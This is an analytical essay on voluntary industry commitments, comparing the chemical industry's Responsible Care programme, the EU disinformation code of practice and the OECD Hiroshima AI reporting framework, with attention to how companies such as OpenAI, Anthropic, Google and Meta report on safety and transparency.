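The industry presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recordable employee injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. It also describes members as five times safer than American manufacturing and three times safer than the wider chemical industry. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) adds that the most serious class of leaks, fires and similar events has fallen by 24%.

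These figures are more informative than a promise to take safety seriously, but they do not show what effect the code had. Members are often large companies with specialist safety staff, and they might have been safer than other manufacturers even without the code. The headline figure also leaves out contractors, whose injury rate fell less, by 11%.

According to the council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), members have cut the intensity of their greenhouse gas emissions by 14% and of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017. These figures don't show whether total emissions fell, because a company that halves its emissions per tonne of product and doubles its output emits as much as before. Hazardous air pollutants, which are closest to what the academic studies measured, fell by only 6%.

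The council also reports more than 2,000 outside audits at members' sites since 2004. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 sites in the audit programme, an average of fewer than two audits per site in over 20 years.

### A mostly American record

All of these statistical tests come from the United States. Canada would be a natural place to repeat them. Its association brought in outside verification in 1994, about a decade before the American one, and has asked at least one member to leave for not doing the required work with local communities.

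Canadian members cut their total emissions, not counting carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues warn that the code was not the only cause, since the government had introduced compulsory emissions reporting, its own voluntary programme and legal limits on some chemicals. But officials and environmental advocates they interviewed agreed with the industry that the code had helped spread the cuts to all members, when a few leading companies might otherwise have made most of them.

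That opinion is hard to test because the association's members accounted for more than 90% of Canadian chemical manufacturing capacity, which left few similar companies outside the code for comparison. The programme may be weaker elsewhere. Moffet and colleagues noted in 2004 that many national associations did not make it a condition of membership, and that many versions in developing countries had no outside checks. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) also found collective action problems in the Australian programme, but came too early to judge its long-term results.

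Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that researchers studying concentrated industries often lack a comparison group, because almost every company adopts a code at the same time. The American chemical industry was unusual because more than a thousand companies were outside the programme. If the few leading AI developers all make the same promise in the same year, researchers will have no similar companies to compare them with.

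## The European code of practice on disinformation

The European Union's code on disinformation is closer to frontier AI than Responsible Care is in the number of large companies involved. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok report under the code on how they deal with false and misleading content, and all but TikTok now also develop AI models. Outside researchers have graded these reports answer by answer. The code gained legal weight in July 2025, so we can see what companies did when their voluntary promises were about to have consequences.

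### From the 2018 code to half-yearly reports

The European Commission, the EU's executive, initiated the code in 2018, and platforms and advertising associations signed it. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) reports that the Commission, national media regulators and others later criticized the code because some commitments were vague, companies had no measurable targets, and nobody independent checked their claims.

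A strengthened version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures on subjects such as advertising on sites that spread disinformation, fake accounts, and support for fact-checkers. Companies choose which measures to sign up to and report on each with written answers, figures or both. Many of the figures should be broken down by EU country. National media regulators developed a common template in consultation with the companies, so readers can compare the companies' answers. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and other members report once a year.

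In Commitment 27, for example, companies promised to help create and fund an independent body that would vet researchers who want sensitive data. Under one of the commitment's measures, a company discloses in writing what funding it has provided, and under another it reports how many research projects have received data.

### Gaps in the first reports

In early 2023, the platforms published their first reports under the new code, totaling 859 pages. Mündges and Park led a team that graded every measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and recorded whether written information or figures were missing.

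| | Google | TikTok | Meta | Microsoft | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Measures with gaps in written answers | 44% | 43% | 52% | 54% | 100% |
| Measures with gaps in figures | 53% | 50% | 65% | 59% | 100% |

The marking was strict, and an answer counted as incomplete if it left out one relevant aspect, so an incomplete mark does not mean that the company wrote nothing. These were also the companies' first attempts at a long new template. But many answers were off the subject. When asked about tools that teach users to think critically about what they read, Meta described an Instagram campaign on privacy settings and managing screen time.

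Twitter, now called X, left many sections of its report empty and filled others with text that seemed to come straight from its website. It withdrew from the code in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk, but the report had shown several months earlier that the company was not meaningfully taking part.

The answers on support for researchers were the worst, with an average grade of 1.6 and gaps in the written information for 83% of measures. Those on support for fact-checkers were second worst, at 1.7. Political advertising got the best grade, 2.2, with no figures missing, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of that section because they banned political advertisements. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked, and earlier research had found that TikTok did not enforce its ban well enough.

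### Counting fake followers

One measure concerns manipulative behaviour, such as running networks of automated accounts or buying followers. Companies were supposed to report what they had done about each of 12 such techniques in each EU country. Microsoft gave figures for four of them on LinkedIn and said it could not compute figures for the other eight, although most of those eight are possible on LinkedIn and other companies had reported on some of them.

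Microsoft's figure for fake followers, one of its four figures, was the number of fake accounts it had found that followed at least one profile or page. A single account can follow hundreds of pages, so this figure does not measure the total number of fake follows.

Suppose LinkedIn finds 400 fake accounts in one half-year, each following 50 pages. It reports 400, although those accounts produced 20,000 fake follows. In the next half-year it finds 40 fake accounts, each following 500 pages. The reported figure falls by 90%, but the number of fake follows is still 20,000. A reader could not use the reported figure to tell whether the problem was growing, or to compare LinkedIn with a company that counted follows.

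TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users. Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%, about 750 times as high. TikTok might have been far better at keeping fake accounts out, or it might have counted only a small fraction of them. Its figure is specific and could have been unfavourable, but it fails the test for meaningful safety information because outsiders had no way to check it.

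### Good reports and good conduct

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed the reports for the first half of 2024. Its assessment, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), graded four companies on eight commitments. Of the 32 grades, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. One of the high grades, for TikTok's work on media literacy, appears as partial elsewhere in the assessment. The worst results were for governance of sensitive data and fact-checkers' access to information, where three of the four companies got a low grade. Botan and Meyer do not count how many figures they could verify, but conclude that no company offered full transparency or independent verification.

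They also surveyed 91 experts, whose opinions sometimes contradicted the grades. TikTok got a high grade for researchers' access to data because it had published clear documentation and the number of applications from each country. But a researcher who had used its data tool rated it "not useful" and complained that the data did not match data collected directly from the site. Meta's report got only a partial grade, yet researchers rated its tools as useful or very useful. Few of the experts had used TikTok's tools, so this comparison is more an illustration than a measurement.

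Microsoft is a clearer example. Its services, LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, got a low grade on all eight commitments, but LinkedIn had the best result of six platforms in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), a study led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. The team collected 3.3 million posts from the platforms in October 2025, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. Fact-checkers then judged a random sample in which widely seen posts were more likely to appear. About 1% of the LinkedIn posts contained false or misleading information, compared with 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X and 8% on Instagram. The team had also asked all six platforms to supply a random sample of posts, and only LinkedIn did.

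These percentages are higher than a user would find in an ordinary feed, because half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. The comparison between platforms is more reliable. Their ranking matches neither the quality of the companies' reports nor membership in the code, since X had left the code and still did better than TikTok and Facebook.

The companies had promised to help develop measurements of this kind. Under the 2022 code, the first "structural indicators", which would show whether disinformation was declining, were due within nine months of signing. The companies and their partners on the code's task-force missed that deadline, and Mündges and Park found no workable proposal. Science Feedback's project is independent of the platforms' reports, but its money comes from a European media fund that Google helps to finance.

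Researchers could directly observe how companies acted on the code's first commitment, which is to stop funding disinformation through advertising. *Before & After* (2024), a study of advertising on misinformation websites, found that popular advertising networks were still serving most of these sites two years after the code appeared and had dropped only those with few visitors. The study has no comparison group, so the problem might have been worse without the code, but the companies had clearly not done what they promised.

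Many of the code's assessors have reasons to want more commitments and more funding. Under the code, companies are supposed to work with EDMO on monitoring, and many fact-checking organisations depend on money from the platforms. But the gaps the assessors describe are mostly in public documents, so anyone can check them.

### Withdrawals before the law applied

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. It also allows the EU to recognise voluntary codes as a way of meeting that duty. The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code for this purpose in February 2025, with effect from 1 July.

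Signing is still voluntary, but an independent auditor now checks each year whether a company has kept the commitments it signed. After a negative finding, the company has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report to the Commission. Regulators can use the code as a benchmark for judging whether a company has reduced its risks. A company that refuses to take part without a good explanation may be breaking the law. Signing does not protect a company either, and Euronews (2025) quoted a senior EU official as saying that it does not "presume innocence".

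In January 2025, shortly before the endorsement, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these with the lists from 2022. The average service had cut its measures by 31%, from about 77 to 53. Many of the remaining measures concern running the code, such as attending its task-force. Excluding those, the average fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8.

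| Part of the code | Average grade for the first reports | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 1.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 2.2 | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Researchers | 1.6 | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising on disinformation sites | 1.9 | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Help for users | 1.9 | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |

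Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they dropped the measures on political advertising because they already banned such ads or soon would. Democracy Reporting International objects that a ban also needs enforcement, and that political actors had recently evaded TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. Google said it dropped the fact-checking measures because they were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its search engine and YouTube.

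Microsoft argued that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to LinkedIn's risks. Science Feedback found a low rate of misinformation on LinkedIn, which gives this argument some support. But in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk of election misinformation as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers as one way it was reducing that risk.

Meta announced on 7 January that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It kept most of its fact-checking measures under the code but said it would review them. TikTok made its remaining fact-checking commitments conditional on similar services doing the same, so it can drop them if Meta drops its own.

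### Did the law drive them out?

The timing and one of the stated reasons suggest that the prospect of audits led companies to withdraw commitments. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures on helping users, because it considered terms such as "media literacy" too open to interpretation. An ambitious but vague promise carries little risk for a company while nobody can enforce it. Once an auditor must judge whether the company has kept it, a cautious lawyer will advise withdrawing it. Democracy Reporting International finds LinkedIn's argument weak, since the code is usually more specific than the law itself and so should be easier to audit. That is true, but a company that signs nothing beyond the law gives auditors fewer specific statements to check.

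Google's withdrawal is the strongest evidence that giving a code legal force can lead a company to drop useful measures. Google was the only company to get high grades from Botan and Meyer for cooperating with fact-checkers and for using their work in its services. It then dropped every measure in that part of the code. In June 2025 it also announced the end of a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results. The feature had shown them more than 120 million times every six months in the EU, by Google's own figures in *Report September 2025* (2025), published on the code's website.

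Other withdrawals removed promises that companies had not been keeping, so the public lost little except the misleading impression that they were being kept. All the platforms left commitment 27, on the independent body for vetting researchers, which was among the worst-graded commitments in the EDMO assessment. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a European network of fact-checkers, describes platforms that had ignored their commitments for years and were now officially abandoning them.

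The political climate changed that winter as well as the law. Donald Trump was returning to the White House, American politicians were attacking the moderation of online content, and Meta had just announced its new policy in the United States. Some companies might have cut their commitments even if the code had stayed voluntary. Nobody can separate the effect of the law from that of the politics, because there are only four companies and all of them revised their lists in the same month.

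### Reports with legal force

X's departure from the code is the best argument for the opposite view, that voluntary reports matter only when a law backs them. X is still bound by the Digital Services Act, which requires it to publish risk assessments and undergo audits. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, partly over its measures against information manipulation. A company that leaves the UN Global Compact, by contrast, no longer has to report to anyone.

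The platforms published their first reports under the new legal status in March 2026, covering the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The grades described above are all for earlier reports, so they are not evidence of whether legal force has improved the answers. Science Feedback measured the share of misleading posts before and after the change, in spring and October 2025. The share rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and stayed roughly the same on Facebook, Instagram and X. The second measurement came three months after the change, too soon to expect much effect.

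Audits of the code began only with the 2025–26 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Some companies had still not published their documents for that cycle in December 2026. Audits began covering a related code on hate speech a year earlier. Seven large platforms had signed that code, and five included the results in their 2025 audit reports.

Auditors can be blunt, as when FTI Consulting found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). But platforms choose their auditors. X hired a different firm after FTI gave it negative opinions in areas that the Commission was investigating, while the other platforms kept their auditors (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*,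 2025).

Compulsory reports have many of the same faults as voluntary ones. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the eight largest social media platforms after the EU standardised the reports the law requires. All eight had problems with completeness, consistency and timeliness, and some submitted conflicting information through different channels.

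The risk assessments can be selective too. X is under investigation over sexual images that its AI chatbot, Grok, allegedly made of people without their consent. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but treated them mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. In Science Feedback's sample from across the platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label.

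The law has kept X subject to regulation and created a consequence for broken promises, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made the reports more informative. The voluntary indicators have sometimes supplemented the law. Until early 2025, the companies' reports under the code were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for public data under the Digital Services Act and how many had succeeded. The Commission evidently still sees value in combining voluntary codes with law. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026) discussed its work on a possible code of conduct on online scams, which would have the same legal status.

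Companies that signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI models already knew that it was backed by binding duties, so they had less reason to make generous promises and withdraw them later.

### Objections on grounds of free expression

Most disinformation is legal. One objection to the code is that a government that could not ban a false statement about vaccines might still press a platform to hide it. The pressure is greater when the same government can fine the platform. This objection has become stronger since 2025, because regulators now use the code as a benchmark, and a company unsure how they will judge its conduct may remove too much content.

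It is also hard to say what counts as disinformation. The code's definition covers false or misleading content spread for profit or to deceive the public that may cause public harm. Science Feedback's fact-checkers could not establish intent from individual posts, so they counted honest mistakes as well. Scholars disagree about how common misinformation is and how much it affects what people believe. The problem remains if everything is left to the companies, because private firms then decide what people may see, with little accountability and no guarantee of users' rights.

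Democracy Reporting International replies that fact-checkers have never been able to delete posts or control what platforms recommend. That is correct, but Meta, for example, reduces the visibility of posts that fact-checkers rate false. The organisation also points out that European countries have long limited speech, as Germany does by criminalising Holocaust denial, but this does not answer the objection about legal speech.

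A false rumour on social media that the border of Ceuta, a Spanish territory in north Africa, was open is believed to have played a large part in a deadly rush of tens of thousands of people in August 2026. The EU told Meta and TikTok to step up their monitoring and fact-checking, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026). Officials could also use this kind of request against a claim that later turned out to be true.

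The free-expression objection applies much more to labelling and hiding posts than to reporting. Publishing the number of fake accounts by country doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and people need figures on removals whether they think platforms remove too much or too little. Concern for free expression also cannot explain why every platform withdrew from the commitment on vetting researchers, which concerned access to data and did not require removing any posts.

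## The Hiroshima Process reports on advanced AI

Google and Microsoft, which report to the EU on disinformation, also answer the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire on AI, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and several dozen smaller organisations. Their answers are published as voluntary reports, which are the closest AI equivalent of the Global Compact's Communication on Progress.

### The code and its 11 actions

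The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. By December its ministers had adopted a set of principles for everyone who works with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code asks them to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
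3. Publish what each system can and cannot do, and what it should and should not be used for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt policies on governance and risk management, and disclose them.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to label or trace AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on safety and on risks to society.
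9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Control the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The wording is broad, much like that of the first Responsible Care codes. A company can say it takes the first action whether it runs one safety test before each release or a thousand.

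In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to finding a way to monitor whether anyone was applying the code, and the group then asked the OECD to design one, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in Paris in February 2025.

### From open questions to tick-boxes

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. One was a yes-or-no question, and the rest allowed written answers of any length. The sections covered all 11 of the code's actions, from identifying risks to "advancing human and global interests".

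Most questions concerned methods. Companies had to describe how they test a system before it leaves development, for instance, but not what the tests found. Bogen and colleagues note that many questions in effect asked whether an organisation does a certain thing, and so drew little detail about how. For example, a company that gives its staff 20 minutes of training in risk management can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it provides such training.

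The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. It has 31 numbered questions, many with several follow-ups. An organisation first states its role: model developer, application developer (which builds products on top of models) or deployer (which uses AI). Each question is marked with the roles it suits, so a hospital that only uses AI can skip the one about training data sources.

The other main change is the addition of tick-boxes. One question in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lists 17 practices for finding risks, including testing by independent outsiders, and asks whether any government AI safety institute took part. The boxes make omissions easier to spot because readers can see which ones a company left empty. Under version 1, a company that never used outside testers could write two pages about its internal testing, and many readers would not notice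 what was missing.

However, a tick does not show how much a company does. A company gets the same tick whether an outside tester spends one afternoon with a model or a team spends six months. The form has a field for the names of the metrics a company uses, not the scores. No question requires a company to give the result of a safety test.

Some of the checkboxes on copyright are closer to legal arguments than to protections for authors. A company can tick a box to report that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, or that it cleans data as part of a "transformative" process. Developers use both terms in court to argue that they may train on copyrighted work without permission.

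The best new questions still call for free-text answers. One asks who has the authority to release a model, what evidence they need and who must sign off. Another asks how a company distinguishes a tolerable risk from an "unreasonable" one, and invites examples of situations in which its own systems could pose an unreasonable risk. A full answer to either could include information the company would rather not publish.

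### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links in its report work. They do not assess or verify the substance of the report. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. A notice on the OECD's register of reports states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

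Eligible organisations must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now part of the OECD's work), or in another country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries that support the Hiroshima Process but whose organisations are or may be excluded, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

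The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for going more than a year without reporting, ignoring a request for more information, giving false information, or acting against its own report. The last two grounds concern substance, but the rules give no method for establishing them. The OECD may ask for supporting evidence in private, which could be the start of real verification, but it does not commit to doing so.

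There is also no complaint procedure. If an employee knew that a company had skipped tests described in its report, no office would have a duty to respond to a complaint. The nearest substitute is a complaint to a National Contact Point. Version 2.0 could make this easier, because companies can now tick a box to say that they use the OECD's due diligence guidance for AI.

### Who reports

The OECD's register lists 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 published in 2026 by the end of November. Organisations submitted 31 of the 2026 reports between June and September, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. It published the other four in November.

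Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026. This count assumes that an unnamed American entry in both years is Google's, which is almost certainly right because Bogen and colleagues list Google among the organisations that reported in 2025. The other nine, which include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had all gone more than a year without reporting by the end of November. Fourteen of the 16 that returned had also taken more than a year, but the OECD was replacing the questionnaire that spring.

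A pledge to report was a poor guide to which organisations would do so. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) published a list of organisations that had promised to complete the new form. The list has 55 names and one blank cell, where Google would fall alphabetically. By the end of November, 20 of the 55 had filed, or 21 of 56 if Google is counted. Another 14 organisations, including Anthropic, filed without appearing on the list. The pledge had no deadline, and more signatories may file soon. The OECD first encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but it will now include reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

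| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported in 2026, by end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

The scheme therefore includes the developers of the three strongest families of models, and so has started better than the Global Compact did with the largest multinationals. But Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have never taken part, and they do not have to explain why. The leading Chinese developers have not taken part either and appear to be ineligible, because China belongs to none of the three groups of countries.

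Most of the other participants have little to do with frontier AI. Only five of the 35 reports in 2026 came from companies in the table. The rest came from organisations such as the Paris public transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The school has reported in both years. Of the 24 organisations in the Brookings count for 2025, three had fewer than ten employees. One of these, the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, used its report to outline how it advises clients.

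Bogen and colleagues found that some small firms used their reports to gain visibility, mixing real content with promotion. A small consultancy gains more from appearing on a list with Google than Google does. This is the incentive behind adverse selection, although there is no evidence that these firms manage AI worse than others.

Government encouragement seems to influence who joins. In 2025 the largest group of reports, nine, came from Japan, where the process began, and no French organisation reported. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris, ten French organisations reported, more than from any other country.

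### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the first version of the questionnaire very differently in reports published on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has 30 pages and answers most questions in full. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has ten pages, and 36 of its 39 answers refer the reader to the company's website, the Transparency Hub, most of them without giving any other information.

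One question asked how a company tests whether a system is ready to leave development. OpenAI's answer began by saying that it "employs rigorous red-teaming processes", which closely matches the kind of sentence that fails the test for meaningful safety information. The answer then gave more specific information, saying that OpenAI had worked with more than 100 outside testers before launching GPT-4o. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The answer also named two independent laboratories, Apollo and METR, that had tested a later model, o1.

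These details are useful because readers could ask Apollo and METR whether they did the work. But the answer did not include any of the testers' findings. Disclosing a large number of testers was unlikely to embarrass the company, and GPT-4o had already been on the market for 11 months.

Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence directing readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its website. The sentence itself contains no safety information, but it passed the OECD's checks because the company had answered the question.

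| Statement from 2025 | Specific | Could have been unfavourable | Outsider can check | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI uses "rigorous" red teaming | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o | Yes | Barely | Partly | No |
| OpenAI describes its training data only "at a high level", partly to protect trade secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic refers to its web page on risk assessments | No | No | No | No |
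| Anthropic publishes a model card or addendum with every release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes from a question about technical documentation, where Anthropic's short answer was better. A model card, or system card, describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Anthropic wrote that it publishes one, or an addendum to an earlier one, with each model release. A single release without either would disprove this. OpenAI wrote that it "typically" publishes system cards for "significant" releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. A missing card would not contradict that, since OpenAI could say the release was not significant.

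Anthropic also stated that its public documents contain every kind of information the question listed, such as the results of safety evaluations and red teaming. Readers can check this by comparing the list with the documents. But these answers show only that the documents exist, so a reader who wants to know how a model behaved has to read the documents.

Neither company reported any safety test results in its answers. The most detailed figures in OpenAI's report concern charitable work, such as a tutoring app being tested in ten Kenyan schools and a farming assistant in 12 Indian states. The mining and energy companies in Boiral's study similarly gave much more space to tree planting than to pollution.

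OpenAI's report also contained cross-references, some of them wrong. When asked about its part in projects on AI safety and on tools for evaluating risk, OpenAI referred readers to its answer about labelling AI-generated images and sound, which hardly covers the subject. Anyone who checked the content would have noticed, but the OECD's staff only had to confirm that there was an answer.

Anthropic's approach is defensible because detailed test results already appear in system cards, and copying them into a questionnaire would take time and might introduce errors. A link to a document with real results can be more useful than several pages of general description. OpenAI's report, too, was most useful for its links to 12 system cards.

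Companies can change the pages they link to, so a reader who follows Anthropic's link in 2027 may be unable to tell what the company was reporting in April 2025. Links also make it harder to compare companies. Bogen and colleagues recommend answering in the form itself, even if this means copying from existing documents.

Both companies filed again under version 2.0. Companies cannot answer the new form's tick-box questions with links, so readers get at least some comparable answers from each company. Companies can still fill the text fields with links. Timing is also still a weakness. The register lists Anthropic's report under the second quarter of 2026, but the OECD did not publish it until 2 October, so a customer choosing a model in the summer could not have used it.

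### Why the answers stay general

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution published the largest independent study of the reports, in which Bogen and colleagues found that these problems were common. They read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for developers or represented civil society.

The 24 reports total 500 pages, and the length of each report had little to do with the risks involved. Microsoft wrote 60 pages. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service company, wrote 43, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

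Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave measurements, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, so a reader could mistake a pilot project for a settled practice.

The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one was mainly about models. If one company writes that it reviews all its products every year, and another writes that it tested one model for bias in five languages, a reader cannot tell which company is more careful.

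Bogen and colleagues noticed that the developers of the largest models sometimes gave less detail than smaller organisations, preferring to refer readers to documents they had written for other purposes. They saw this as a paradox because these companies have the staff to answer in detail and face the most public scrutiny. A likely reason is that journalists, competitors and lawyers read what a well-known developer publishes, so each new sentence carries some risk, whereas a small firm welcomes the attention.

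Selective disclosure would be hard to detect in reports like these. Researchers could measure it in environmental reports because Trucost had a list of the pollutants relevant to each company, but nobody has a similar list of the tests each AI developer has run. Version 2.0 supplies a common list of practices, but not of results. A fairer test would be to check whether companies mention incidents that outsiders already know about.

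The survey is the weakest part of the study. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents do not represent the AI field. About half knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness is probably lower among people who do not follow AI policy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Neither fact seems to have softened the conclusions about large developers. The close reading matters more than the survey because anyone can repeat it with the published reports.

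The OECD reached a more favourable conclusion from almost the same material. It published its analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. In a press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That claim is stronger than the reports can support, because they contain only developers' own accounts, which the OECD had not checked.

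The OECD's more detailed findings are better supported, because they describe differences between the reports. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary, notes that large technology companies described more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to risks for society as a whole. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Most organisations said they told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks.

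### Early findings on AI agents

Version 2.0 has already produced information that the first version probably would not have. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, introduced the 31 reports submitted that summer. A second OECD article, *Governing agentic AI*, followed in December and examined what the reports contained about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence, for example by sending emails or changing files.

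Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage these risks over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, meaning the model and the tools, data and other software it can access.

That last figure matters because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it has access to. A model that writes harmless replies in a chat window could delete a company's records if someone connects it to the database. Testing the model alone would not reveal this danger. One of the more thorough answers came from a firm with fewer than ten employees, which examines each tool for "what it could do without human action".

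Perhaps the most useful finding is that six organisations build or use agents but reported no specific way of identifying the risks from those agents. This omission reflects badly on them, and readers can see it because every organisation received the same question. Under version 1, the six could have written about risk in general. The individual reports are public, so a customer can find out which organisations they are.

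Eight is a minimum for the number of organisations that assess the whole system, because others may do so without having described it. But the ticks may overstate what happens in practice, because nobody has verified them. Organisations that volunteer for such a scheme may also be more careful than the rest, in which case the figures would make users of agents in general look more careful than they are.

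### Benefits for companies and their customers

The best argument for the scheme is that preparing a report helps the organisation itself. Several participants told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* also cites internal benefits that participants reported.

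Under Version 2.0, companies report who can approve the release of a model. If a company's lawyers name the chief executive and its engineers name the head of research, the company has found a gap in its procedures before an emergency. The company benefits from finding this gap even if nobody reads the report.

The evidence for the benefits of reporting comes from organisations that chose to take part, and nobody has compared them with similar organisations that did not. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants, mostly Japanese companies, and some found the exercise worthwhile, but the interviews cannot show that it made any AI system safer. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the framework's design, and so know it best, had reported by the time of the Brookings study.

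A shared vocabulary is another benefit. One company may count any harmful answer as an "incident", while another counts only a breach of its security. If the first reports 400 incidents and the second three, readers can't tell from those numbers which company is safer. Version 2.0 defines several of its terms, and participants have asked for a common glossary. Agreed definitions would be useful even if the scheme ended, because later laws could adopt them.

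Customers may gain the most from comparable answers. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants could look up whether each supplier logs its agents' actions and whether a person can interrupt them. It could then write those answers into the contract, which would make the supplier's voluntary statement legally binding. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses and has reported in both years, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that such openness helps a company compete. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers should consider good reports when they award contracts.

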